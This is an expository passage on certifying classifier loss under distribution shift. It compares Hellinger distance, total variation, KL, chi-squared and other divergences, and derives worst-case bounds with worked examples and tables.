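The drawback is that the radius now describes the distance between two distributions that nobody knows in full. Applying the formula to samples from them does not give this distance. For example, two sets of photographs from the same camera normally have no image in common, so the formula gives 1 although the true distance is 0.

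Balls centred on a sample still have uses. Weber and colleagues mention Duchi and Namkoong (2019), who use an f-divergence ball whose radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a sample of n examples. The distributions in such a ball mostly reweight the test examples. The worst reweighting raises the average loss by a margin that depends on the variance of the loss, and with a suitable radius the raised average is at least the true average loss under P with high probability. The method accounts for finite-sample error, but because the radius shrinks with n, it does not account for a change of environment.

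### Invariance and nearness

The invariance of H also explains why it does not depend on how near two data points are. Encryption turns nearly identical images into completely different files but leaves H unchanged.

Any distance with the same invariance has this limitation. Suppose point b is very close to point a, and point c is far from both. A recoding that swaps b and c and leaves all other points fixed is one-to-one, and it turns a shift of all the data from a to b into a shift of all the data from a to c. An invariant distance must therefore assign both shifts the same size, and H assigns 1.

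A distance that depends on how close data points are to each other cannot have all of this invariance. The Wasserstein distance is defined using a ground metric, a distance between individual data points, and it changes when that metric does. For the two distributions of lengths, its simplest version is 0.5 in metres and 50 in centimetres.

For a black-box model, ignoring the distance between inputs does little harm, because the loss may change sharply even between neighbouring inputs. If the developer knows that the loss changes slowly, a Hellinger ball does not use that knowledge.

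## Total variation, KL and the other f-divergences

The squared Hellinger distance is one of the f-divergences, which Csiszár and, separately, Ali and Silvey introduced in the 1960s. Each one averages f(q/p) under P, where f is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. The function f determines how much an outcome adds to the divergence if it becomes twice as common, becomes fifty times as common or disappears.

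The table gives f for five members of the family and each divergence's value for three shifts: a fair coin that changes to 60% heads, a rise in pneumonia from 0.1% to 5% of patients, and new data of which 1% do not overlap with P.

| Measure | f(t) | Coin | Pneumonia | 1% new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger, H² | 1 − √t | 0.0051 | 0.0187 | 0.0050 |
| Total variation, TV | ½ max(t − 1, 1 − t) | 0.100 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
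| Kullback-Leibler, KL(Q‖P) | t ln t | 0.0201 | 0.148 | infinite |
| Chi-squared, χ² | (t − 1)² | 0.040 | 2.40 | infinite |
| Hockey-stick with γ = 2 | max(t − 2, 0) | 0 | 0.048 | 0.010 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. For the coin, it is 0.1, the increase in the probability of heads. The KL divergence is the average of ln(q/p) under Q. The chi-squared divergence is the average under P of the squared relative change in density.

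The hockey-stick divergence has a parameter γ of at least 1 and equals the largest value of Q(B) − γP(B) over all events B. When γ = 1, it equals total variation. For larger γ, outcomes that become at most γ times as common contribute nothing, so the divergence is zero for the coin. Its name comes from the graph of f, which is flat up to γ and then rises in a straight line.

The coin's shift is twice as large as the pneumonia shift in total variation but one-sixtieth as large in chi-squared. The difference comes from the ratio of 50 for sick patients. At t = 50, (t − 1)² for chi-squared is 2,401 and t ln t for KL is 196, but ½(t − 1) for total variation is 24.5.

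*Hockey stick f-divergences* shows that every f-divergence is a weighted combination of hockey-stick divergences. For smooth f, the weight at each γ is the curvature f″(γ), which is constant for chi-squared, 1/γ for KL, and 1/(4γ^1.5) for squared Hellinger. Of the three, chi-squared therefore gives large likelihood ratios the most weight and squared Hellinger gives them the least.

Papers differ in their conventions here too. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f does not change the divergence, so some write ½(√t − 1)² for H². *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) uses a total variation that is twice the one above. The order of the arguments matters for KL, which is 0.148 if pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5% and 0.046 if it falls from 5% to 0.1%.

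### Rényi divergence

The Rényi divergence of order α, for positive α other than 1, is

D_α(Q‖P) = 1/(α − 1) · ln ∫ q^α p^(1−α) dμ.

At order α = ½, the integral in the Rényi divergence is the affinity A and the factor in front is −2, so the divergence is −2 ln A, or −2 ln(1 − H²). The divergence approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that it never decreases as α rises. For the coin, the values at orders ½, 1 and 2 are 0.010, 0.020 and 0.039.

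Rényi divergences add over independent items. At order ½, this additivity is the product rule for affinities in logarithmic form. Certificates based on adding noise to inputs use both Rényi and hockey-stick divergences.

If Q is P conditioned on an event with probability s, the Rényi divergence of Q from P is ln(1/s) at every order. A shift that leaves only the 5% of inputs that a classifier gets wrong therefore has a divergence of ln 20 ≈ 3.0.

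### Why processing cannot increase a divergence

By the data-processing inequality, applying the same processing to data from P and data from Q cannot increase any f-divergence between their distributions.

The proof starts with the simplest form of processing, which merges two outcomes into one. Let the outcomes have probabilities p₁ and p₂ under P, and q₁ and q₂ under Q. After the merger, the ratio is

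(q₁ + q₂)/(p₁ + p₂),

which is the average of q₁/p₁ and q₂/p₂ with weights proportional to p₁ and p₂. Because f is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values. Multiplying by p₁ + p₂ gives

(p₁ + p₂) · f((q₁ + q₂)/(p₁ + p₂)) ≤ p₁ f(q₁/p₁) + p₂ f(q₂/p₂).

The left side is the merged outcome's contribution to the divergence, and the right side is what the two outcomes contributed before. Any fixed rule on discrete data is a series of such mergers. For continuous data, the same argument works with an average over all inputs that give the same output. If the processing is random, we can first attach a random number to each item, drawn in the same way under P and Q. This leaves every ratio q/p unchanged, and the rest of the processing is a fixed rule.

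Computing a loss is a form of data processing, so it cannot increase an f-divergence. The 0-1 loss reduces each labeled input to a binary outcome, which is an error with probability e under P and e′ under Q. If the divergence between Q and P is at most r, the divergence between the two distributions of this outcome is also at most r. The largest e′ that satisfies this condition is a certified upper bound on the error under Q.

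No smaller bound is valid for a black box. Consider the Q that multiplies P's density by e′/e on every error and by (1 − e′)/(1 − e) on every correct answer. The ratio q/p depends only on whether the answer is right, so the divergence between Q and P equals the divergence between the coins.

For total variation the condition gives e′ ≤ e + ρ. For chi-squared it is (e′ − e)² / (e(1 − e)) ≤ r, so

e′ ≤ e + √(r · e(1 − e)).

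The term e(1 − e) is the variance of the 0-1 loss. For any loss ℓ between 0 and M, the total variation certificate becomes E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + Mρ. In the worst case, a share ρ of the data moves from the lowest loss to the highest.

### How the measures bound one another

Hellinger distance and total variation satisfy

H² ≤ TV ≤ H√(2 − H²).

The left inequality holds because the geometric mean √(pq) is never below the smaller of p and q. Its integral A is therefore at least ∫ min(p, q) dμ, the probability mass that P and Q share, which equals 1 − TV. Hence H² = 1 − A is at most TV.

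For the right inequality, we write |p − q| as |√p − √q| · (√p + √q). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the integral of this product is at most √(∫ (√p − √q)² dμ) · √(∫ (√p + √q)² dμ) = √(2H²) · √(4 − 2H²). Total variation is half the integral of |p − q|, so it is at most H√(2 − H²).

The coin example nearly reaches the upper limit, with a TV of 0.100 against a limit of 0.1005. TV equals the lower limit if a particular 1% of the data disappears and a new kind of data replaces it. P and Q then agree wherever they overlap, so TV and H² are both 0.01. The pneumonia example falls between the limits, with 0.019 ≤ 0.049 ≤ 0.193.

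The KL divergence has a lower bound in terms of H:

KL(Q‖P) ≥ −2 ln(1 − H²) ≥ 2H².

This holds because KL is −2 times the average of ln √(p/q) under Q. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so KL is at least −2 ln A. Since −ln(1 − x) ≥ x, −2 ln A is in turn at least 2(1 − A). For the coin, KL is 0.0201, −2 ln A is 0.01015 and 2(1 − A) is 0.01013. For a Gaussian whose mean moves by δ, KL is δ²/(2σ²), which is twice −2 ln A.

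By Pinsker's inequality, KL ≥ 2 TV². The two sides are almost equal for the coin, where KL is 0.0201 and 2 TV² is 0.0200. The χ² divergence bounds KL from above: KL ≤ ln(1 + χ²) ≤ χ².

Since H and TV bound each other, one cannot approach zero without the other. A small KL divergence also forces both to be small, but the reverse does not hold. For example, replacing one millionth of the data with points outside the original distribution's support gives a TV of 0.000001 but an infinite KL divergence of the new distribution from the original.

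KL can be much larger than H or TV even when every event possible under Q is also possible under P, and chi-squared can be much larger still. If an event has probability one in ten billion under P and 1% under Q, TV is 0.01, KL is 0.17 and chi-squared is about a million.

TV does limit KL when the data have finitely many outcomes, each with probability at least p_min under P. Sason and Verdú cite a result of Csiszár and Talata that, in the notation used here, KL is at most 4 TV²/p_min. This bound is 0.08 for the coin. In the pneumonia example it is 9.6, while the actual KL is 0.148, so rare classes make the bound nearly useless.

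A Hellinger certificate therefore also gives a KL certificate. Every Q with a KL divergence of at most r lies within Hellinger distance √(1 − exp(−r/2)) of P, which is 0.0706 for r = 0.01. The converse fails because no KL ball of finite radius contains a whole Hellinger ball.

### What each ball contains

Suppose that Q puts a share m of its probability on outcomes that have probability zero under P. These outcomes add nothing to the affinity, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the rest contributes at most √(1 − m). If H is at most ρ, then 1 − ρ² ≤ √(1 − m), so

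m ≤ ρ²(2 − ρ²).

A Hellinger ball of radius ρ = 0.1 lets the shifted distribution place at most 1.99% of its mass on outcomes that have zero probability under the original distribution. A total variation ball has a simpler limit on this mass, m ≤ ρ. A KL or chi-squared ball allows no mass on such outcomes at any finite radius.

Kuhn and colleagues trace the difference to how fast f grows. For new data, the ratio t goes to infinity, and these data add m times the limit of f(t)/t to the divergence. That limit is infinite for KL, where f(t)/t is ln t, and for chi-squared, where f(t)/t is about t. The limit is ½ for TV, and also for squared Hellinger when f is written as ½(√t − 1)².

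A ball defined by KL(Q‖P) allows data to disappear. If a share c of the data under P is missing under Q and the rest is scaled up, KL(Q‖P) is −ln(1 − c), so a radius of 0.1 permits the loss of up to 9.5% of the data. A ball defined by KL(P‖Q) can include distributions with new data, but it excludes any Q that entirely lacks something P has. Kuhn and colleagues call this second ball the likelihood ambiguity set, because in the discrete case it contains the distributions that make the observed sample sufficiently likely.

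The total variation ball of radius ρ contains every mixture in Huber's contamination model with contamination share ρ, because replacing a share ρ of the data moves the distribution by at most ρ in TV. The ball also contains distributions in which all the removed data are data the model got right. Huber's model excludes these because it scales down all the original data by the same factor, so the certified error with 1% contamination is 5.95% under Huber's model and 6.0% under TV.

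### Losses without an upper limit

A Hellinger or TV certificate needs a loss with a known maximum. The squared error of a temperature forecast, for example, can be arbitrarily large. A Hellinger or TV ball of any positive radius contains distributions that put some small share m of the data where the loss is L, which raises the average loss by about mL. L has no limit, so the worst-case risk is infinite.

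Excluding new outcomes does not help if P already allows arbitrarily large errors. Suppose the forecast errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of one degree. An error of 20 degrees is possible but extremely rare, and a distribution that makes such errors much more common can still be close to P in Hellinger distance.

Chi-squared and KL rise steeply with such large ratios. For chi-squared, the change in average loss is the average of (q/p − 1)(ℓ − E_P[ℓ]) under P, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

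E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + √(χ²(Q‖P) · Var_P(ℓ)).

The loss needs a finite variance but no maximum. For KL, a formula of Donsker and Varadhan, which Kuhn and colleagues derive, gives for every s > 0

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(sℓ)]) / s.

This bound is useful only if the average of exp(sℓ) is finite for some positive s. Otherwise, as Duchi and Namkoong (2018) point out in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the worst-case risk in a KL ball is infinite.

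In the temperature example, the squared error has mean 1 and variance 2. With a chi-squared radius of 0.04, its worst-case average is at most 1 + √0.08 ≈ 1.28. With a KL radius of 0.02, the worst-case average is 1.31, and a wider Gaussian attains it. If the developer instead scores forecasts by the fourth power of the error, the loss has mean 3 and variance 96. The chi-squared bound is then 4.96, but the KL worst case is infinite because the average of exp(sℓ) is infinite for every s > 0.

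These certificates do not cover a sensor that starts producing readings it never gave under P, since both divergences are then infinite. They are useful if the developer is confident that P contains everything that can happen and worries only that the frequencies might change.

### Ambiguity sets in optimization

Operations researchers use f-divergence balls when the outcomes are known but their probabilities are uncertain. In *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities*, Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2013) studied linear optimization problems with these balls, including Hellinger, KL and chi-squared balls. They showed that a computer can still find the best decision efficiently for most of the usual choices of f. Their examples include asset pricing and a newsvendor who sells several items.

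In these problems the ball is centred on observed frequencies and often serves as a confidence set for the true ones. *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (2019) gives a standard recipe for the radius with m possible outcomes and N samples:

r = f″(1)/(2N) × (the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom).

For two outcomes the quantile is 3.84. With 1,000 samples, the KL radius is 0.0019. For squared Hellinger distance, f″(1) is ¼, which gives H² ≤ 0.00048, or H ≤ 0.022.

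The recipe fails for total variation, whose f has a corner at 1 and therefore no second derivative there. It is also an approximation that holds only for large N. The quantile is roughly m for m outcomes, so the samples must greatly outnumber the outcomes. Class frequencies can easily meet this condition, but images have far too many possible outcomes.

Ben-Tal and colleagues also required every distribution in the set to be absolutely continuous with respect to the centre. If the centre is a sample, the set then contains only reweightings of the observed examples, even for Hellinger and TV. Kuhn and colleagues note that this reduces the search for the worst distribution to a finite convex problem.

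To cover shifts in the data, Duchi and Namkoong use f-divergence balls whose radius stays fixed as the sample grows. They train a model to minimise the worst-case risk over the ball. For chi-squared with radius r, that risk is the smallest value, over all numbers η, of

η + √(1 + r) · √(E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²]),

where (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds η, or zero if it does not. Only losses above the best η count, so a larger radius shifts attention to the hardest examples. (They define chi-squared with an additional factor of ½, so a radius of 0.04 here is 0.02 in their paper.)

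In their experiments, the trained models performed somewhat worse on average but better on difficult subpopulations. Robustness also requires more data. Their family of divergences has a parameter k, with KL at k = 1 and chi-squared at k = 2. At k = 2, the gap between the learned model and the best possible one shrinks roughly like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. At k = 1.5, it shrinks roughly like 1/∛n, so halving it takes eight times the data. They consider the choice of f and the radius an open question and suggest testing candidates on deliberately dissimilar subsets of the training data.

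KL and chi-squared are still the usual choices. *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2026), for example, treats them as the two representative divergences.

For a small KL radius r, the worst-case risk is approximately

E_P[ℓ] + √(2r · Var_P(ℓ)).

This follows from the Donsker-Varadhan bound. For small s, ln E_P[exp(sℓ)] is about s times the mean plus s²/2 times the variance. The bound then becomes the mean plus s · Var/2 + r/s, which is smallest at s = √(2r/Var). *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (2013) analysed small KL radii in this way for stochastic simulations. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-case sensitivity*, extended the result to every smooth f by replacing r with r/f″(1).

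Since f″(1) is 1 for KL, 2 for chi-squared and ¼ for squared Hellinger, KL ≈ χ²/2 ≈ 4H² for small shifts that keep all ratios near 1. For the coin, the three quantities are 0.0201, 0.0200 and 0.0203. Gotoh and colleagues show that the worst case under total variation, by contrast, rises in proportion to the radius and depends on the range of the loss instead of its variance.

The KL expansion is an approximation and can fall below the true worst case, so a certificate has to use the exact value. For the classifier with 5% error and the coin's KL radius of 0.0201, the expansion gives a worst-case error of 9.4%, while the exact value is 9.9%.

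### Certificates for the 5% classifier

The table below gives the certified error of the classifier with 5% error under P. In each row, the radius equals the size of the shift, measured in the distance used. Each entry is the largest error e′ that satisfies the two-coin condition.

| Shift | TV | Hellinger | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mean moves by 0.1σ | 9.0% | 7.4% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
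| A 50% feature rises to 60% | 15.0% | 10.3% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5% | 9.9% | 16.6% | 20.5% | 38.8% |
| 1% new data | 6.0% | 10.2% | none | none |

Total variation gives the best certificate for contamination and for a sharp rise in a rare class. It gives the worst in the first two rows, because common outcomes change only slightly there. The Hellinger certificate is never the best of the four, and never the worst when all four exist.

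The Hellinger bound of 10.2% for 1% new data is looser because the Hellinger ball also contains other shifts. Its radius of 0.071 is almost exactly the distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time. The ball includes a distribution with no new data in which errors are about twice as common as under P. That distribution is at a total variation distance of 0.052 from P, well outside the TV ball of radius 0.01.

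The advantage of Hellinger over TV grows as the model becomes more accurate. With an error of 0.1% instead of 5%, the certificate for the 60% feature is 10.1% under TV and 1.7% under Hellinger. The TV certificate adds ten percentage points to the error regardless of the model, while the Hellinger margin shrinks with the variance of the loss.

Knowing more about the shift can give a tighter bound than any of the four. If no outcome becomes more than 1.2 times as common, as in the coin example, the error cannot exceed 1.2 × 5% = 6%. This condition means that the hockey-stick divergence with γ = 1.2 is zero.

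The properties that matter for choosing among these measures are as follows, with ρ as the radius in the measure named in each row:

| Measure | Range | Metric | New data allowed in the ball | Losses it can certify | Independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellinger, H | 0 to 1 | yes | up to ρ²(2 − ρ²) | bounded | affinities multiply |
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | yes | up to ρ | bounded | at most the sum |
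| KL(Q‖P) | 0 to infinity | no | none | average of exp(sℓ) finite for some s > 0 | add up |
| Chi-squared | 0 to infinity | no | none | finite variance | 1 + χ² multiplies |
| Hockey-stick, γ > 1 | 0 to 1 | no | up to ρ | bounded | no simple rule |
| Rényi, order ½ | 0 to infinity | no | up to 1 − exp(−ρ) | bounded | add up |

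## The worst-case loss within a given Hellinger distance

For the 0-1 loss, the worst error in a Hellinger ball can be found by comparing two Bernoulli distributions. Weber and colleagues derive a formula that also works for every other bounded loss. It depends on the loss only through its mean under P, its variance under P, and its largest possible value M. They adapted a matrix argument that quantum chemists use to bound the average value of a measured quantity.

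### Expected losses as inner products

The proof uses g = M − ℓ. For the 0-1 loss, g is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, so its average is the accuracy. A lower limit on the average of g under Q gives an upper limit on the average loss under Q.

The vectors √p and √q have length 1, and their inner product is the affinity A = 1 − H². Multiplying √p by g at every outcome gives a third vector, g√p. Its inner product with √p is

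∫ √p · g√p dμ = ∫ g p dμ = E_P[g],

so an expected value is an inner product too. Call this number m. It equals M − L, where L is the average loss under P. The squared length of g√p is E_P[g²] = m² + V, where V is the variance of the loss under P. The remaining inner product, x = ∫ g√(pq) dμ, is unknown because it involves Q.

A Gram matrix lists the inner products of a set of vectors with one another. For these three vectors it is:

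| | √q | √p | g√p |
|---|---|---|---|
| √q | 1 | A | x |
| √p | A | 1 | m |
| g√p | x | m | m² + V |

The determinant of a Gram matrix is the squared volume of the slanted box that the vectors span, so it cannot be negative. Writing it out gives

−x² + 2Amx + (1 − A²)(m² + V) − m² ≥ 0.

The left side is a downward-opening parabola in x. It is non-negative only between its roots, Am ± √((1 − A²)V), so x is at least Am − √((1 − A²)V).

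To get from x to the average of g under Q, we write g√(pq) as √(gq) · √(gp). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, x is at most √(E_Q[g]) · √m, so E_Q[g] ≥ x²/m. Inserting the lowest possible x gives

E_Q[g] ≥ (Am − √((1 − A²)V))² / m.

This step is valid only if the number being squared is not negative, which limits how small A can be. Replacing g by M − ℓ and A by 1 − ρ² turns the inequality into the theorem. For every Q with H(P, Q) ≤ ρ,

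E_Q[ℓ] ≤ L + 2C√V + ρ²(2 − ρ²) · [M − L − V/(M − L)],

where C = (1 − ρ²)√(ρ²(2 − ρ²)). The radius has to satisfy

ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/√(1 + (M − L)²/V).

At the largest permitted radius, the squared number is zero and the bound equals M. For larger radii, the only bound is M, which holds for any model.

When ρ is small, the second term, 2C√V, grows in proportion to ρ, and the last term grows in proportion to ρ². The second term also depends on how much the loss varies from one input to the next. The factor ρ²(2 − ρ²) in the last term is the largest share of new data that a Hellinger ball allows, and each new item might have the maximum loss M. For the classifier with 5% error and ρ = 0.1, the three terms are 5.0%, 6.1% and 1.8%, for a total of 12.9%.

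Because of the variance term, two models with the same average loss can have quite different certificates. Suppose two models both average 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. One has a loss of 0.2 on every input, so its bound at ρ = 0.1 is 0.216. The other has a loss of 1 on a fifth of inputs and 0 on the rest, so its bound is 0.324. Weber and colleagues conclude that training a model to keep both the mean and the variance of its loss low lowers a bound on its worst-case risk.

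The theorem covers one fixed model and depends on that model only through its losses. Bounds that hold for a whole class of models at once also need a measure of the class's complexity, which is hard to compute for many practical problems. Other researchers have since used the theorem unchanged. For example, *C-RAG* (2024) applies it to language models that look up documents, and *Aggregation Weighting of Federated Learning via Generalization Bound Estimation* (2023) applies it to models that many devices train together.

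### Error rates as angles

For the 0-1 loss, M = 1, the mean is the error rate e and the variance is e(1 − e). The bound then shortens to

e′ ≤ sin²(arcsin√e + arccos(1 − ρ²)).

This follows from writing φ = arcsin√e and θ = arccos A. Then m = 1 − e = cos²φ and √V = sin φ cos φ, so the bound on E_Q[g] becomes (cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ)² = cos²(φ + θ). Since E_Q[g] is the accuracy under Q, the error is at most sin²(φ + θ).

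On the circle of coins, φ is the angle between the classifier's coin and a coin that never lands on "error". Moving to another distribution within Hellinger distance ρ can change this angle by at most θ. For a classifier with 5% error, φ is 12.9°. If ρ = 0.1, θ is 8.1°, so the angle can grow to 21.0°, which corresponds to a certified error of 12.9%. If ρ = 0.2, θ is 16.3° and the certified error is 23.8%.

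The two-coin condition gives the same value, so this is the exact worst case. At ρ = 0.1, the worst-case Q makes each input the classifier gets wrong 2.58 times as common and every other input 0.917 times as common. Its affinity with P is 0.99, so it lies on the edge of the ball. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022), which applies the theorem to subpopulations, describes the theorem as having no tightness guarantee yet, but the angle formula provides one for a single population and the 0-1 loss.

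The certified errors for several classifiers are:

| Error under P | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 14.0% | 25.4% |
| 5% | 8.5% | 12.9% | 23.8% | 36.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% | 20.0% | 32.4% | 46.4% |
| 20% | 25.9% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 60.5% |

The limit on the radius requires the two angles to add up to at most 90°, which is equivalent to ρ² ≤ 1 − √e. For 5% error, the largest radius is 0.88. At that distance, Q can consist entirely of inputs the classifier gets wrong.

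The Gram matrix also gives a lower bound, since x cannot exceed the larger root and the argument also applies to ℓ in place of M − ℓ. For error rates, the lower bound is sin²(φ − θ) if θ ≤ φ and zero otherwise. The classifier with 5% error on P therefore has an error between 0.7% and 12.9% on every distribution within Hellinger distance 0.1 of P.

Conformal prediction can use the angle formula in reverse. *Robust Validation* (2020) shows that, for many f-divergence balls, finding the worst-case quantile of the scores reduces to a problem about a single coin. The paper assumes that f(t)/t grows without limit, which excludes the squared Hellinger distance, but the reduction still works because data the original distribution could not produce can at worst count as errors. To guarantee 90% coverage throughout a Hellinger ball of radius 0.1, the angle for the original distribution must be 18.4°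 − 8.1° = 10.3°, which corresponds to a 3.2% chance of missing the right answer. The cutoff therefore moves from the 90th to about the 97th percentile of the scores.

### Losses with more than two values

A loss such as a capped squared error takes many values, and its mean and variance do not describe it completely. The exact worst case depends on the whole distribution of the loss under P. One more use of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives it. For any number η above M,

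A = ∫ √(q(η − ℓ)) · √(p/(η − ℓ)) dμ ≤ √(η − E_Q[ℓ]) · √(E_P[1/(η − ℓ)]).

Squaring both sides and solving for the average loss under Q gives

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ η − (1 − ρ²)² / E_P[1/(η − ℓ)].

Every η ≥ M gives a valid bound, and the smallest of these bounds is the worst-case risk. This dual problem replaces a search over all distributions Q for the highest loss with a search over a single number, η, for the lowest bound. Ben-Tal and colleagues developed this kind of duality for f-divergence balls around discrete distributions, and Kuhn and colleagues credit Shapiro (2017) with extending it to general distributions. Those results cover balls without new data, and allowing new data with losses up to M adds the condition η ≥ M.

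The bound is exact because the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality becomes an equality when q is proportional to p/(η − ℓ)². Relative to P, this Q gives more weight to outcomes with higher loss. If this reweighting of existing data does not reach the allowed Hellinger distance at η = M, Q puts the remaining probability on new data with loss M.

The Gram bound equals this value for every radius only if the loss takes at most one value besides M. Equality requires the Gram determinant to be zero and the Cauchy-Schwarz step to be exact. The determinant is zero when √q is a linear combination of √p and g√p, which makes √(q/p) a linear function of g. The Cauchy-Schwarz step is exact when q/p is constant wherever g is positive. Both conditions can hold if g has only one positive value, but if it has more, they hold together only when Q = P.

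For any possible mean, variance and M, however, some loss with that mean and variance takes only two values, M and one other. The Gram bound is exact for that loss, so those three numbers alone cannot give a smaller bound. A developer who has the individual losses can get a smaller bound from the dual.

Suppose a loss is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under P, and ρ = 0.1. The table shows both bounds for three values of M:

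| Largest possible loss M | Exact worst case | Gram bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.581 | 0.587 |
| 2.5 | 0.581 | 0.620 |
| 10 | 0.698 | 0.770 |

The average loss under P is 0.5, so with M = 2.5 the Gram bound allows an increase of 0.120, while the true maximum increase is 0.081. The exact value is the same for M = 1 and M = 2.5 because the worst Q contains no new data. Relative to a loss of 0, a loss of 1 is about 2.7 times as common under this Q as under P. With M = 10, the worst Q adds new data with a loss of 10, which makes up about 1.9% of the total.

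For very small radii, both bounds are close to L + 2√2 · ρ√V and differ only in terms of order ρ². These terms start to matter at smaller radii if the loss rarely comes near M. A loose cap M, perhaps chosen to be safe, raises the Gram bound even where it has no effect on the true worst case.

### Bounds from a finite test sample

Weber and colleagues replace L and V with upper limits calculated from n test examples. For the mean they use Hoeffding's inequality,

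L ≤ (sample mean) + M√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

and for the standard deviation an inequality of Maurer and Pontil (2009),

√V ≤ (sample standard deviation) + M√(2 ln(2/δ) / (n − 1)).

Each inequality fails with probability at most δ/2, so by the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is at most δ. Since the theorem's bound increases with both L and V, substituting their upper limits gives a certificate that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

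The formula printed in their paper lacks one term. When ρ is zero, it reduces to the claim that the true loss is at most the sample mean, which is false about half the time. Inserting the two inequalities directly restores the missing term, the Hoeffding margin M√(ln(2/δ)/2n). For the 0-1 loss with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this margin is 1.6 percentage points.

With the term restored, a classifier that makes 5% errors on the sample has these certificates at ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01:

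| Test examples | Certified error |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 18.4% |
| 10,000 | 15.3% |
| 50,000 | 14.0% |
| no limit | 12.9% |

Weber and colleagues point out that sharper inequalities than Hoeffding's exist for losses with low variance. For the 0-1 loss, the variance inequality is also unnecessary, because the error rate determines the variance. If the classifier makes 500 errors in 10,000 examples, an exact binomial calculation bounds the true error at about 5.5%, and the angle formula then gives a worst-case error of 13.7% instead of 15.3%.

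The dual also needs only one concentration inequality. If the developer fixes η before looking at the sample, 1/(η − ℓ) lies between 1/η and 1/(η − M), so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its average. For the evenly spread loss with M = 1, 10,000 examples and η = 2.57, this gives a certificate of 0.596. The Gram bound, which needs two inequalities, gives 0.611.

### Tests on images and text

Weber and colleagues tested the certificate on four standard datasets, with a large pretrained network for each:

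| Dataset | Task | Model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | photographs in 1,000 classes | EfficientNet-B7 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs in 10 classes | DenseNet-121 |
| Yelp | reviews | BERT |
| SNLI | pairs of sentences | DeBERTa |

They used 2,000 test examples for Yelp and 10,000 for SNLI. Computing the certificates takes one pass of the model over the test examples, so the size of the network hardly matters. The results are curves of certified loss against Hellinger distance. To the researchers' knowledge, these were the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind on ImageNet.

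For the 0-1 loss, however, a non-vacuous certificate is a low standard, because by the angle formula any classifier's certified error stays below 100% until ρ² reaches 1 − √e. The radius at which the certified error passes 50% is more useful. It is ρ = 0.39 for a classifier with 5% error and ρ = 0.23 for one with 20% error.

They also certified two other measures of performance. One, the Jensen-Shannon loss, compares the model's predicted probabilities with the correct label. It is 0 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 100%, about 0.05 at 90%, 0.31 at 50%, and 1 at 0%. Since this loss takes many values, the dual would give smaller bounds than the ones they computed.

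For the AUC, they trained networks to separate two randomly chosen classes in each dataset, water ouzels (a kind of bird) from stoves in ImageNet and birds from horses in CIFAR-10. The relevant bound here is the lower bound on performance. If the AUC is 95% under P, and the distributions of positive and negative examples each shift by a Hellinger distance of at most 0.1, the radius for pairs is 0.141 and the AUC stays above 83%.

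#### Random label shifts

For CIFAR-10 and Yelp, Weber and colleagues made the 100,000 random changes to the class frequencies by thinning out some classes, removing others and adding classes the model had never seen. They plotted the actual loss after each change against the certificates. The upper and lower bounds held, with a clear gap between them and the actual losses. The gap is the more informative result, because the bounds should always hold if the theorem is correct.

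They explain it by saying that random changes are unlikely to include the worst one and that a label shift cannot produce every distribution in the ball. They also note that class frequencies are hard to sample well when a dataset has many classes, so the corresponding plots for ImageNet and SNLI are in an appendix.

#### Coloured digits

The classifier of coloured digits has e = 0 under P. If a share c of the images has swapped colours, the affinity is √(1 − c), so the angle formula gives a worst-case error of sin²θ = c. This equals the actual error if the classifier gets every swapped image wrong, and any remaining gap is due to sampling error.

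Weber and colleagues describe the certificates in this test as quite tight, as expected, because they built the shift from inputs on which the model fails. The test shows that a plausible shift can reach the worst case, but many do not, as the random label shifts show.

They also compared their certificate with two based on the Wasserstein distance, on artificial data, and found it much tighter as networks grew.

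### Shifts in the ball that will not happen

Weber and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who expects only the class frequencies to change still has to accept a bound for every distribution within Hellinger distance ρ. The worst-case loss over label shifts within that distance is at most the worst-case loss over all distributions within it, and usually lower.

Suppose a classifier has two equally common classes, with errors of 2% and 8%, for an overall error of 5%. Label shift can change only the mix of the two classes. With ρ = 0.1, the mix can move from 45° to as far as 53.1° on the circle, which makes the harder class at most 64% of the data. The worst-case error under label shift is then 0.36 × 2% + 0.64 × 8% = 5.8%, while the certificate for every shift within the same distance is 12.9%.

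The difference arises because the worst Q makes misclassified inputs more common within each class, which raises the error from 2% to 5.4% in the easier class and from 8% to 19.6% in the harder one. Label shift, by definition, leaves the distribution of inputs within each class unchanged.

The dual can be adapted to label shift by treating each class as one outcome, with the class's error rate as its loss. If p(y) is the frequency of class y and e(y) its error, the worst case is the smallest value of

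η − (1 − ρ²)² / Σ [p(y) / (η − e(y))]

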